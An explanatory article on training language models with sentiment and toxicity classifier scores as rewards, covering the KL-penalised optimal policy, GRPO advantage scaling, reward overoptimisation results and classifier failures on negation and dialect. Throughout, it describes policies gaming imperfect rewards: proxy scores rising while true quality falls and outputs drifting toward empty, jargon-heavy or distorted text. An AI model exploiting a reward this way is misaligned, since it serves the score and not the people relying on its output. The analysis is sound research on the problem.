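# What sentiment and toxicity classifiers reward when language models are trained on their scores

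## What these classifiers are and how one becomes a reward

A sentiment or toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a number, such as the probability that a review is favourable or that readers would find a comment toxic. Many of these programs were first used to sort text. Newspapers, for instance, used them to find the comments a moderator should look at first. Since at least 2019, researchers have also used them to train language models, which generate text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. The language model writes something, the classifier scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely, with no person reading the text in between. Training therefore pushes the language model towards whatever raises the score. Whether that matches what people mean by "positive" or "not toxic" depends on the texts and labels used to build the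 classifier.

### How a classifier gets its number

Developers first collect texts, such as comments or product reviews. People then label the texts, unless they already have labels, such as the star ratings on reviews. Next, the developers take a neural network that has already learned general patterns of the language and train it further ("fine-tune" it) to predict the labels. RoBERTa, the network inside several of the classifiers below, got its general training from raw text with no human labels, according to *RoBERTa base model*, a page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. The network learns English from this general training and later learns from the labels which comments count as toxic.

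The trained network computes an unbounded score and converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, the unbounded score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. A network with several labels computes one raw score, or logit, for each label, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. With two labels, the log-odds is the difference between the two logits.

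### What the labellers judged

Most sentiment classifiers are trained on reviews. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes a popular one, a compact network called DistilBERT trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Others are trained on Amazon product reviews, where the customer's star rating can supply the label. Sentiment models for tweets add a third label, neutral. A review label records only whether the reviewer liked the film or product, but researchers apply these classifiers to stories and dialogue that don't review anything.

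Emotion classifiers use names of feelings as labels. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends on the emotion of the model's conversation partner. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) has a simulated user produce a reply and an emotion, and gives the language model a reward of +1 if the emotion is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) prompts GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, for an emotion score ten times and takes the average, instead of using a fixed classifier. The prompt defines what is scored, as labelling instructions do for a trained classifier.

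The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. It scores each submitted comment from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a disrespectful, rude or unreasonable one that would probably drive someone out of the conversation, and lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes. Slides that Jigsaw showed at Data Council give the question behind the label as whether the comment would make *you* leave. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that the 2022 version had 38 million training records. They took comments from the service's live traffic, translated them into multiple languages and had people label them for toxicity. English dominates the set. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the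 models, explains the toxicity score as a text's similarity to comments that people have called toxic.

Unitary's Detoxify is a family of three publicly downloadable models. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the page for one of them, traces the training data to three public Jigsaw competitions. The first model was trained on Wikipedia comments, the second on Civil Comments, and the third on both, with translations. Up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and the wording of those options closely follows Perspective's definition. Civil Comments holds public comments written between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language news sites, and TensorFlow's *civil comments* page notes that the labellers could not see the comment each one was replying to.

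Hugging Face's tutorial for TRL, its library for reinforcement learning on language models, uses a hate-speech classifier from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Vidgen and colleagues first trained a RoBERTa classifier on eleven public datasets with 468,928 entries in total. They then hired 20 annotators to write texts that would fool it, retrained it on those texts, and repeated the process. The tutorial uses the "R4 target", the classifier that the annotators were trying to fool in the fourth round, so its training data stops at round three. Vidgen and colleagues upsampled the second-round data by a factor of one hundred. That round had roughly 8,000 training texts, so the copies outnumber the entries in all eleven public datasets together.

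Those annotators were judging hate, which the project defines as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics" such as religion or ethnic origin. Calling one person an idiot is toxic by Perspective's definition but is not hate by this one. Yet the tutorial calls the classifier's two outputs "neutral" and "toxic". The original eleven datasets mix hate labels with toxicity labels, so the score measures something between hate and toxicity.

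### One pass of reinforcement learning

The language model in training is called the policy because it gives every possible output a probability. A frozen copy from before training is the reference model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this kind of training at OpenAI, with a sentiment classifier that they had trained on Amazon reviews. Each pass started with a prompt, an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book. The policy wrote 24 more tokens. The classifier scored the excerpt and continuation together, and its log-odds that a review is positive became the reward. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then shifted the policy's probabilities slightly towards outputs that scored better than expected and away from the rest. The full run used two million such samples.

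The number that PPO raises has a second part:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the output, r the classifier's score, π the policy's probability for that output and ρ the reference model's. The subtracted term is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs. If an output scores r = 3 and the policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the reference model is, then with β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × ln 20, or about 1.5, which reduces the reward from 3 to about 1.5.

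A sentiment classifier does not measure whether text is coherent or on topic. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty for moving away from the reference model to preserve both, and they expected incoherent text without it. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) compared training with and without the penalty on IMDb film reviews. Without it, the policy easily reached a high sentiment score, but the text's perplexity rose, meaning that an ordinary language model assigned it a lower probability.

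### Putting the classifier in the reward's place

The classifier's only role in the training loop is to supply the reward, r. Any function that maps text to a number can do this. It doesn't need usable gradients for each token, because reinforcement learning requires only a score for the finished text.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) set the reward r for a whole output y to 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y). An output with a toxicity score of 0.55 earns 0.45, all of which the training loop assigns to the last token. They compared this with a reward for each sentence, equal to the Perspective score of the text before the sentence was added minus the score after. If the running toxicity score after each of three sentences is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.55, and the empty text counts as 0, the sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05.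 Their sum, −0.55, is the whole-output reward shifted by a constant, so both versions rank finished outputs identically, but the sentence-level version penalizes the second sentence specifically for the toxicity it added.

The sentence reward lowered toxicity scores more than the whole-output reward did, and it raised perplexity less. Wu and colleagues started from GPT-2 large, sampled four outputs per prompt, took the highest of the four toxicity scores, and averaged it over all prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the whole-output reward, and 0.081 with the sentence reward. Perplexity was 9.58, 11.75 and 9.77 respectively. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, which also supplied the reward, so they show that the policy learned to produce text that Perspective scores as less toxic.

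Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, the TRL tutorial, uses the raw logit of the "neutral" label as the reward. Its developers also tried the softmax probability and a logarithm of the toxicity score, and found that training converged more smoothly on the logit. Such choices change what the policy is rewarded for. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) rewards film-review continuations with the probability of the desired sentiment, plus the share of distinct words in the text to discourage repetition. *IDRF* (2026) trains a model to write damning fashion reviews and uses the log-probability of the one-star class. The table gives the classifier's part of the reward for four values of p, the probability of the label training favours.

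| Reward | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Wu and colleagues; *dFlowGRPO* |
| ln p | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.001 | *IDRF* |
| ln(p/(1−p)) | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 | Ziegler and colleagues |

Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the first two rewards and 2.3 to the third. A reward based on probability barely increases once the classifier is nearly certain. Log-odds keep increasing, so a policy that already writes plainly positive text can still gain reward by making it more positive, and only the KL penalty limits this. The tutorial's logit is also unbounded, and because it leaves out the logit for "toxic", it can rise while the probability of "neutral" stays the same.

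Some tasks need a second term in the reward. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences, combines a classifier's non-toxic probability with a measure of how closely the rewrite matches the original in meaning. With the classifier alone, any harmless sentence would count as a good rewrite of any toxic one.

### Reward, filter and metric

Developers can also use the same classifier as a filter or a metric. To filter a dataset, they score its texts and drop those above a threshold. To evaluate a finished model, they score its outputs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), for example, counts an output as toxic if Perspective scores it above 50%. When the classifier is used as a reward, training steers the model towards high scores, including those the classifier gives by mistake. The texts scored by a filter or metric were written without regard to the score,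 so an experiment on one use is weak evidence about another.

The TRL tutorial uses classifiers to select prompts, give the reward and grade the results. Its prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings from the web with Perspective scores attached. The developers kept only prompts scoring above 0.3, so that the model would produce enough toxic text to learn from. The hate-speech model gave the reward, and a toxicity metric graded 400 outputs before and after training. The average toxicity score fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and from 0.170 to 0.151 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so if the samples are independent, the standard error of each drop is about 0.02. The smaller model's drop is more than four times that, but GPT-J's is about the same size as the standard error and could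 be due to chance.

*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) repeats the set-up with the same hate-speech model as the reward, but grades with a different classifier, also taken from the TRL example. Using a separate grader is good practice in principle. But the prompts are in English, and this grader's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, begins with the language code for Danish, so its independence from the reward may not help much.

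### Why people take a classifier off the shelf

Human judgement is slow and expensive. Ziegler and colleagues bought 5,000 human comparisons to train a reward for positive style, and that was a cheap case. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used a ready-made sentiment classifier to rank four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, producing 150,000 comparisons without human labellers. The experiment defined the classifier as the "ground-truth" reward and tested how well a training method raises a known score. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the score tracks sentiment. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) does much the same, rescaling a classifier's probability to run from −1 to 1 and treating anything above zero as acceptable.

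Using a classifier as the reward saves human labelling but can produce text that people like less. In Ziegler and colleagues' human evaluation, labellers preferred text from the policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to text from the one trained on the Amazon classifier 77% of the time.

Perspective was also free and easy to call. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study it. They list its response time of 100 milliseconds, its 18 languages and Google's standing among its attractions, and count 29 papers that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The service was less convenient for reinforcement learning. The free tier allows one query a second, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026). At that rate, the two million samples in Ziegler and colleagues'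 run would take 23 days to score, and the sentence-by-sentence reward multiplies the number of queries. Jigsaw granted larger quotas on request, but a classifier that runs on the researcher's own machine avoids the problem.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, with no direct help for migration. It attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* nevertheless reports over 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts. These scores can support later comparisons on those texts, but they cannot serve as a reward, because a policy in training writes new text at every step. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun Wu and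 colleagues' experiment with its original reward, 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y).

Hartmann and colleagues consider several replacements, including Detoxify, OpenAI's free moderation service, and guard models such as Llama Guard, which are language models that check a text against a written policy. OpenAI can change the model behind its service without changing the name, and a guard model's result depends on who wrote the policy. Researchers can store the files for Detoxify and the TRL tutorial's hate-speech model, so a reward built on either will give the same text the same score next year.

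## How optimisation turns a scoring error into a behaviour

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives two harmless sentences probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 of being non-toxic. A moderator who uses the classifier to sort comments would let both through, but a policy trained on the scores learns to write the first sentence more often and the second less often. The size of the shift depends on β, on whether the reward is a probability or log-odds, and on any rescaling by the training algorithm. An exact formula gives the shift for training with a KL penalty.

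### The policy that training aims for

For one prompt, the average of the penalised reward over the policy's outputs is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y))]

The sum runs over every possible output y. To find the policy that makes J largest, define

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Put that into J, and the reference probabilities cancel:

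J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So π* is the best policy. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to check their sentiment runs. They sampled many continuations from the reference model, reweighted them by e^(r/β), and compared the result with PPO's. After two million samples PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training approaches, though a particular run may stop before reaching it.

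For any two outputs a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Only the difference between the two scores affects the ratio, and halving β squares the factor by which that difference multiplies it. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. With an imperfect reward, the highest-scoring text can be gibberish, as the next section shows.

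Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the case they work through, the reward is the log-probability that a text is non-offensive and β is 1. Then e^r is that probability, p(y), and π*(y) = ρ(y)p(y)/Z is Bayes' rule. You could sample from this distribution without training by generating texts with the reference model and keeping each one with probability p(y).

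But p comes from the classifier, so the policy has learned what the reference model would write given that the classifier passes the text, which differs from what it would write given that the text is harmless. Bayes' rule applies in the same way whether the scores are correct or mistaken. A smaller β increases the effect of the mistakes. With β = 0.1, the weight on each text becomes p¹⁰, which would be the chance of passing ten independent checks, but here all ten use the same classifier and repeat its mistakes.

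On this reading, training can fail either because the target distribution is wrong or because the policy doesn't reach it. Longer runs and better algorithms help only with the second problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, each of which tilts the policy. It constructs a two-output example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the training data. When two phrasings are equally harmless, the true part is the same for both, so only the spurious part leads training to favour one over the other.

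### Two harmless phrasings

Suppose the two sentences from the start are the only ones the model could write for this prompt. The reference model writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The first has odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19 of being non-toxic, and the second has odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, e^r equals the odds, so the ratio of first to second grows from 9 to 9 × 19/4 = 42.75. The second sentence's share therefore falls from 10% to 1/43.75, or 2.3%.

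| Reward | β | Factor favouring the first phrasing | Share of the second phrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (reference model) | – | 1 | 10% |
| p | 1 | 1.16 | 8.7% |
| p | 0.1 | 4.48 | 2.4% |
| ln p | 1 | 1.19 | 8.6% |
| ln(p/(1−p)) | 1 | 4.75 | 2.3% |
| ln(p/(1−p)) | 0.5 | 22.6 | 0.5% |

Training on log-odds with β = 1 does about as much damage here as training on probability with β = 0.1. Two experiments with the same β can therefore lead a model to exploit the same scoring error to very different degrees, depending on which form of the score each one uses.

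Log-odds can differ widely between texts whose probabilities are both close to 1. If the two phrasings scored 0.999 and 0.99, training on log-odds with β = 1 would favour the first by a factor of about 10, even though the classifier rates both as almost certainly fine and the difference may be meaningless.

Applied to the same scores, a filter with a cut-off of 0.9 removes the second phrasing completely, while one with a cut-off of 0.75 keeps both and leaves the 90–10 split unchanged. In the Bayesian picture, a filter multiplies each reference probability by 1 or 0, so a scoring error matters only if it moves a text across the cut-off. In reinforcement learning, every difference in score matters, even between texts on the same side of the cut-off.

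The example is simpler than real training and probably understates the effect. A language model does not store each sentence separately, so training it against one phrasing can also make similar phrasings less likely. If the classifier penalises a whole way of speaking, as the measured gaps for African American English suggest, many prompts push the policy away from it at once.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

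So far the reward has entered training as the classifier computed it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, rescales it first. The policy writes several outputs for one prompt, and each output gets an "advantage":

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the division makes advantages comparable across prompts whose rewards have different ranges.

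If seven of eight outputs score 0.98 and one, equally harmless, scores 0.95, the mean is 0.97625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0099. An output's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the lower-scoring output gets −0.02625/0.0099, or about −2.65, and the other seven get about +0.38 each. For any gap g > 0 between the two scores, the lower-scoring output is 7g/8 below the mean and the standard deviation is √7·g/8, so g cancels and the output's advantage is −√7.

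So a harmless sentence at 0.95 and an abusive one at 0.05 get the same push if the other seven outputs in the group score 0.98. Using log-odds instead of probabilities makes no difference either, because the result is the same for any group with one low score and seven equal higher ones. Some software computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, in which case the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives −2.47. Implementations also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the size of the gap no longer cancels out once it is about as small as that constant.

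Dividing this group's reward by 0.0099 also weakens the KL penalty, because it makes the reward about a hundred times larger relative to the penalty, much like cutting β a hundredfold.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with reward models that gave nearly identical scores to similar images. Dividing by the small spread of those scores exaggerated the differences between them, which *Pref-GRPO* calls an "illusory advantage". The scores kept rising while the images got worse, drifting towards an unnaturally dark style under one reward model and oversaturated colours under another. The paper's fix compares images in pairs and uses each image's win rate as the reward. This changes both the reward model and the spread of the rewards, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the harm came from the division.

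Evidence from text is more relevant, though it comes from rewards other than toxicity or sentiment scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks with an added bonus for intermediate steps. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonus differed between attempts. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turned tiny differences into full-sized advantages, and training collapsed. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reviews that result and notes that removing the division or dropping the all-fail groups can prevent the collapse. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the same division makes models overconfident when they are trained to predict chance events.

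*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are right-or-wrong and groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes training maximise 2 arcsin √s rather than s, the success rate. The slope of that function is 1/√(s(1−s)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. An improvement on a nearly solved prompt therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement on a prompt with a 50% success rate. If "success" means passing a toxicity check, an ordinary model already succeeds on most prompts, so the extra weight goes to the few outputs the classifier still flags, many of which may be false positives.

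The division does not always matter much. On a set of opinion-survey questions, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that it had almost no effect in groups of two and gave slightly worse results in groups of four. The paper's experiments nevertheless leave it out, as does Dr. GRPO, a widely used variant. Without the division, the harmless sentence at 0.95 gets an advantage of −0.026 and the abuse at 0.05 gets −0.81, which restores the proportion between them. But both advantages are still negative, so the policy still learns to avoid the harmless sentence, only more slowly. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also finds a bias in estimates that judge outputs against their group, which the division rescales but does not remove.

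### Why test accuracy says little

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of held-out texts that it labels correctly. Both phrasings in the worked example are harmless and score above 0.5, so the classifier labels both correctly, but training on its scores nearly eliminates one of them.

Errors in the other direction can be worse. If one in a thousand of the reference model's outputs is a bad text that the classifier scores 0.999, and the rest are good texts that it scores 0.95, the classifier is 99.9% accurate. With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, each bad text has a weight of 999 against 19 for a good one, so bad texts make up 5% of the optimal policy's output. At β = 0.5, the weights are squared and the share rises to 73%. With probability as the reward and β = 0.1, the share is 0.16%.

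*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general case from the same formula for π*. It assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the reference model's outputs, and that the classifier's scores have the same spread but may rank the outputs incorrectly. The density of the trained policy at score u is then proportional to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, 63% of the policy's outputs come from the top tenth of scores and less than 1% from the bottom half. A classifier that ranks the top tenth correctly but misranks the rest still leads to nearly the best possible policy at moderate KL. If the classifier reverses the order at the top, the policy looks acceptable at small KL, but its quality collapses as KL grows.

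Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs from a model, produces the same concentration without any training. With N = 64, the chosen output comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, note that a defect confined to that top 1% would barely change any average that developers normally report. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the outputs, so it picks the same one whether the scores are probabilities or log-odds.

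How badly a larger N hurts depends on how the errors are distributed. In Gui and colleagues' analysis, with errors that are independent of quality, normally distributed errors only slow the improvement. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality, and the selected output is no better than a random one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats right and wrong answers separately. Right answers may score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best right one. For normally distributed scores this happens at around

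N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means are 1 apart, N is about 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 260 when they differ by 0.3. A developer can't tell from the classifier's average accuracy which case applies.

Gui and colleagues examined real outputs across several subjects and many learned reward models. Failures at the top of the scale were rare, and all occurred in code generation. But their data had at most 32 outputs per prompt, too few to reveal a defect that appears only in the top one in ten thousand. A reinforcement-learning run can go through millions of outputs, so it could reach such a defect.

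A policy must also sample a high-scoring error before training can reinforce it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, wrong scores on sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect within a given training time. In two million samples, a one-in-a-thousand text appears about 2,000 times, even before training makes it more common, while a one-in-ten-billion text will probably never appear. The outcome therefore depends on the highest-scoring text that the policy can reach from its starting point, which in one experiment with emotion scores was an empty output.

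Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicted how much the language model improved, as measured by a separate reward model. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that should be harmless in theory. These were general reward models for chat, but there is no obvious reason why accuracy on news comments would be a better predictor.

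Their category of benign errors needs care when the reward is a toxicity score. They class an error as benign if it gives an output a score below the policy's current average, because such an output will not attract probability and the policy can usually find something equally good to write. A false positive fits that description. If the policy stops using a harmless phrasing, a dialect or the name of a group, average quality may not fall. But the omission harms people who use that dialect or belong to that group, and a measure of average quality will miss that harm.

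### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens as training goes on. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

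The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. For best-of-N the peak comes at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so a later, higher peak. Larger policies gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

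Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the policy leaving the range of texts on which the proxy was trained. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length even after it has stopped helping. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Shortcuts in sentiment and toxicity classifiers can fail in the same way as the length shortcut. They may fail sooner, because ready-made classifiers were trained on film reviews or news comments, while Gao and colleagues' proxies were trained on the kind of text that the policy produced at the start.

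Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised policy also gets high scores on new prompts, but the scores measure the wrong thing. Testing the policy on more prompts with the same classifier would therefore not expose the problem. A second reward model can, if its errors are different. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models, and after about 150,000 samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

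*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

It is less clear whether the KL penalty prevents the fall. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty acted like stopping early, and the gold score at any given KL was no better with it than without it. They warned that this might depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that well-tuned training with the penalty stayed stable where training without a reference model overoptimised. It also reports severe overoptimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters at a KL that was tolerable for models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion, so no single KL value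 is safe for every model.

A small KL doesn't guarantee that a rising proxy reward means better answers, either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal questions in which the proxy reward rose between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was still below 0.01. Such logs often average KL over tokens, which gives a smaller figure than the KL for whole answers, but a developer watching the log would have seen nothing alarming. By the end of training, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had gone from right to wrong, and 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

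More comparison labels delay the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could reach. They used best-of-N and the e^(r/β) reweighting from the start of this section, applied to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The peak score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies that square root by only 1.4. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, clearly did not fit.

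Their labels all came from the gold model, sometimes with random noise added. Extra labels can average out random noise. But if the people labelling comments consistently mark one dialect as more toxic, a classifier trained on more of their labels will learn the same gap more precisely, and by the formula for π*, what the policy writes will shift in the same way.

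## Sentiment classifiers: the words they rely on and the text they produce

Reviewers usually state their opinion in plain words. Phrases like "excellent" or "waste of money" predict a review's label so well that a classifier can label most reviews correctly without accounting for how the rest of the sentence changes what those words mean. Average accuracy on reviews therefore doesn't show whether a classifier has learned to account for context. To test this, researchers write sentences whose meaning calls for a different label than their individual words suggest.

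### Negation and contrast

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues turned this into a systematic method called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). A tester picks an ability, such as handling negation, and writes a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing. Software fills the gaps to produce many sentences whose correct labels are known. Other tests edit real tweets about airlines. Swapping one city for another should not change the score, and adding "You are lame" should not raise it.

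They ran the tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. They also tested RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT, both fine-tuned on the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives the percentage of sentences each one got wrong.

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
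| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | positive | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
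| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | positive | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The company is Australian." | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

BERT's accuracy was 92.7% on the film-review benchmark and 91.5% on the benchmark sentences that contain a negation. In a real review, other words usually indicate the opinion too, but the CheckList sentences leave those words out. BERT failed 85% of the "but it wasn't" sentences and RoBERTa failed 7%, but RoBERTa's benchmark accuracy was only two points higher, so a developer choosing a reward by benchmark accuracy would have seen almost no difference between them.

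The result in the last row has a simpler cause. The film reviews were labelled only positive or negative, so BERT and RoBERTa had no neutral examples to learn from. Ribeiro and colleagues counted any probability between one third and two thirds as neutral, but the scores for plain statements of fact mostly fell outside that range. Using such a classifier as a reward would push a policy towards some facts and away from others for no good reason.

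The contrast errors could train a policy to avoid writing about fears that turn out to be unfounded, although readers may well find such endings happy. Suppose the reference model ends a story half the time with "She thought the trip would be awful, but it wasn't" and half the time with "The trip was lovely". If the classifier gives the first ending a probability of 0.1 of being positive and the second 0.99, their odds are 1/9 and 99. With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, training makes the second ending 891 times as likely as the first.

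The opposite error, scoring a complaint that contains "great" as praise, is probably less dangerous. To exploit it, the policy would have to write an elaborate negation, but ordinary praise is simpler to write and gets as much reward.

### Whether current classifiers do better

The film-review version of DistilBERT still handles negation badly. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, edited about 200 short reviews and checked whether the model's label changed. Replacing words with synonyms never changed the label, typing errors changed it in 1.5% of cases, and reordering the words changed it in 3.5%. Negation should have reversed the label but did so in only 28.5% of cases.

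That figure probably overstates the fault. Simple templates inserted the negations, and adding "not" doesn't always reverse a review's sentiment. A review with three complaints stays negative if one of them is negated. But the output stayed steady under synonyms and reordering, and mostly didn't change when "not" was added. One would expect this combination from a classifier that largely adds up the sentiment of individual words.

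*The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (2026) reports that BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA tended to miss the neutral class and push scores toward the extremes. In customer-service messages, offensive wording strongly affected the scores, but the classifiers missed polite complaints. A language model trained on such scores could keep producing complaints as long as they were polite.

Researchers continue to use these networks on text unlike their training data. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) scores app-store reviews with a RoBERTa model built for tweets, on the grounds that such networks handle negation and sarcasm better than word lists. That may be true, but a network can outperform word lists and still handle both poorly. The study acknowledges the mismatch between tweets and app reviews and uses manual checks to reduce its effect.

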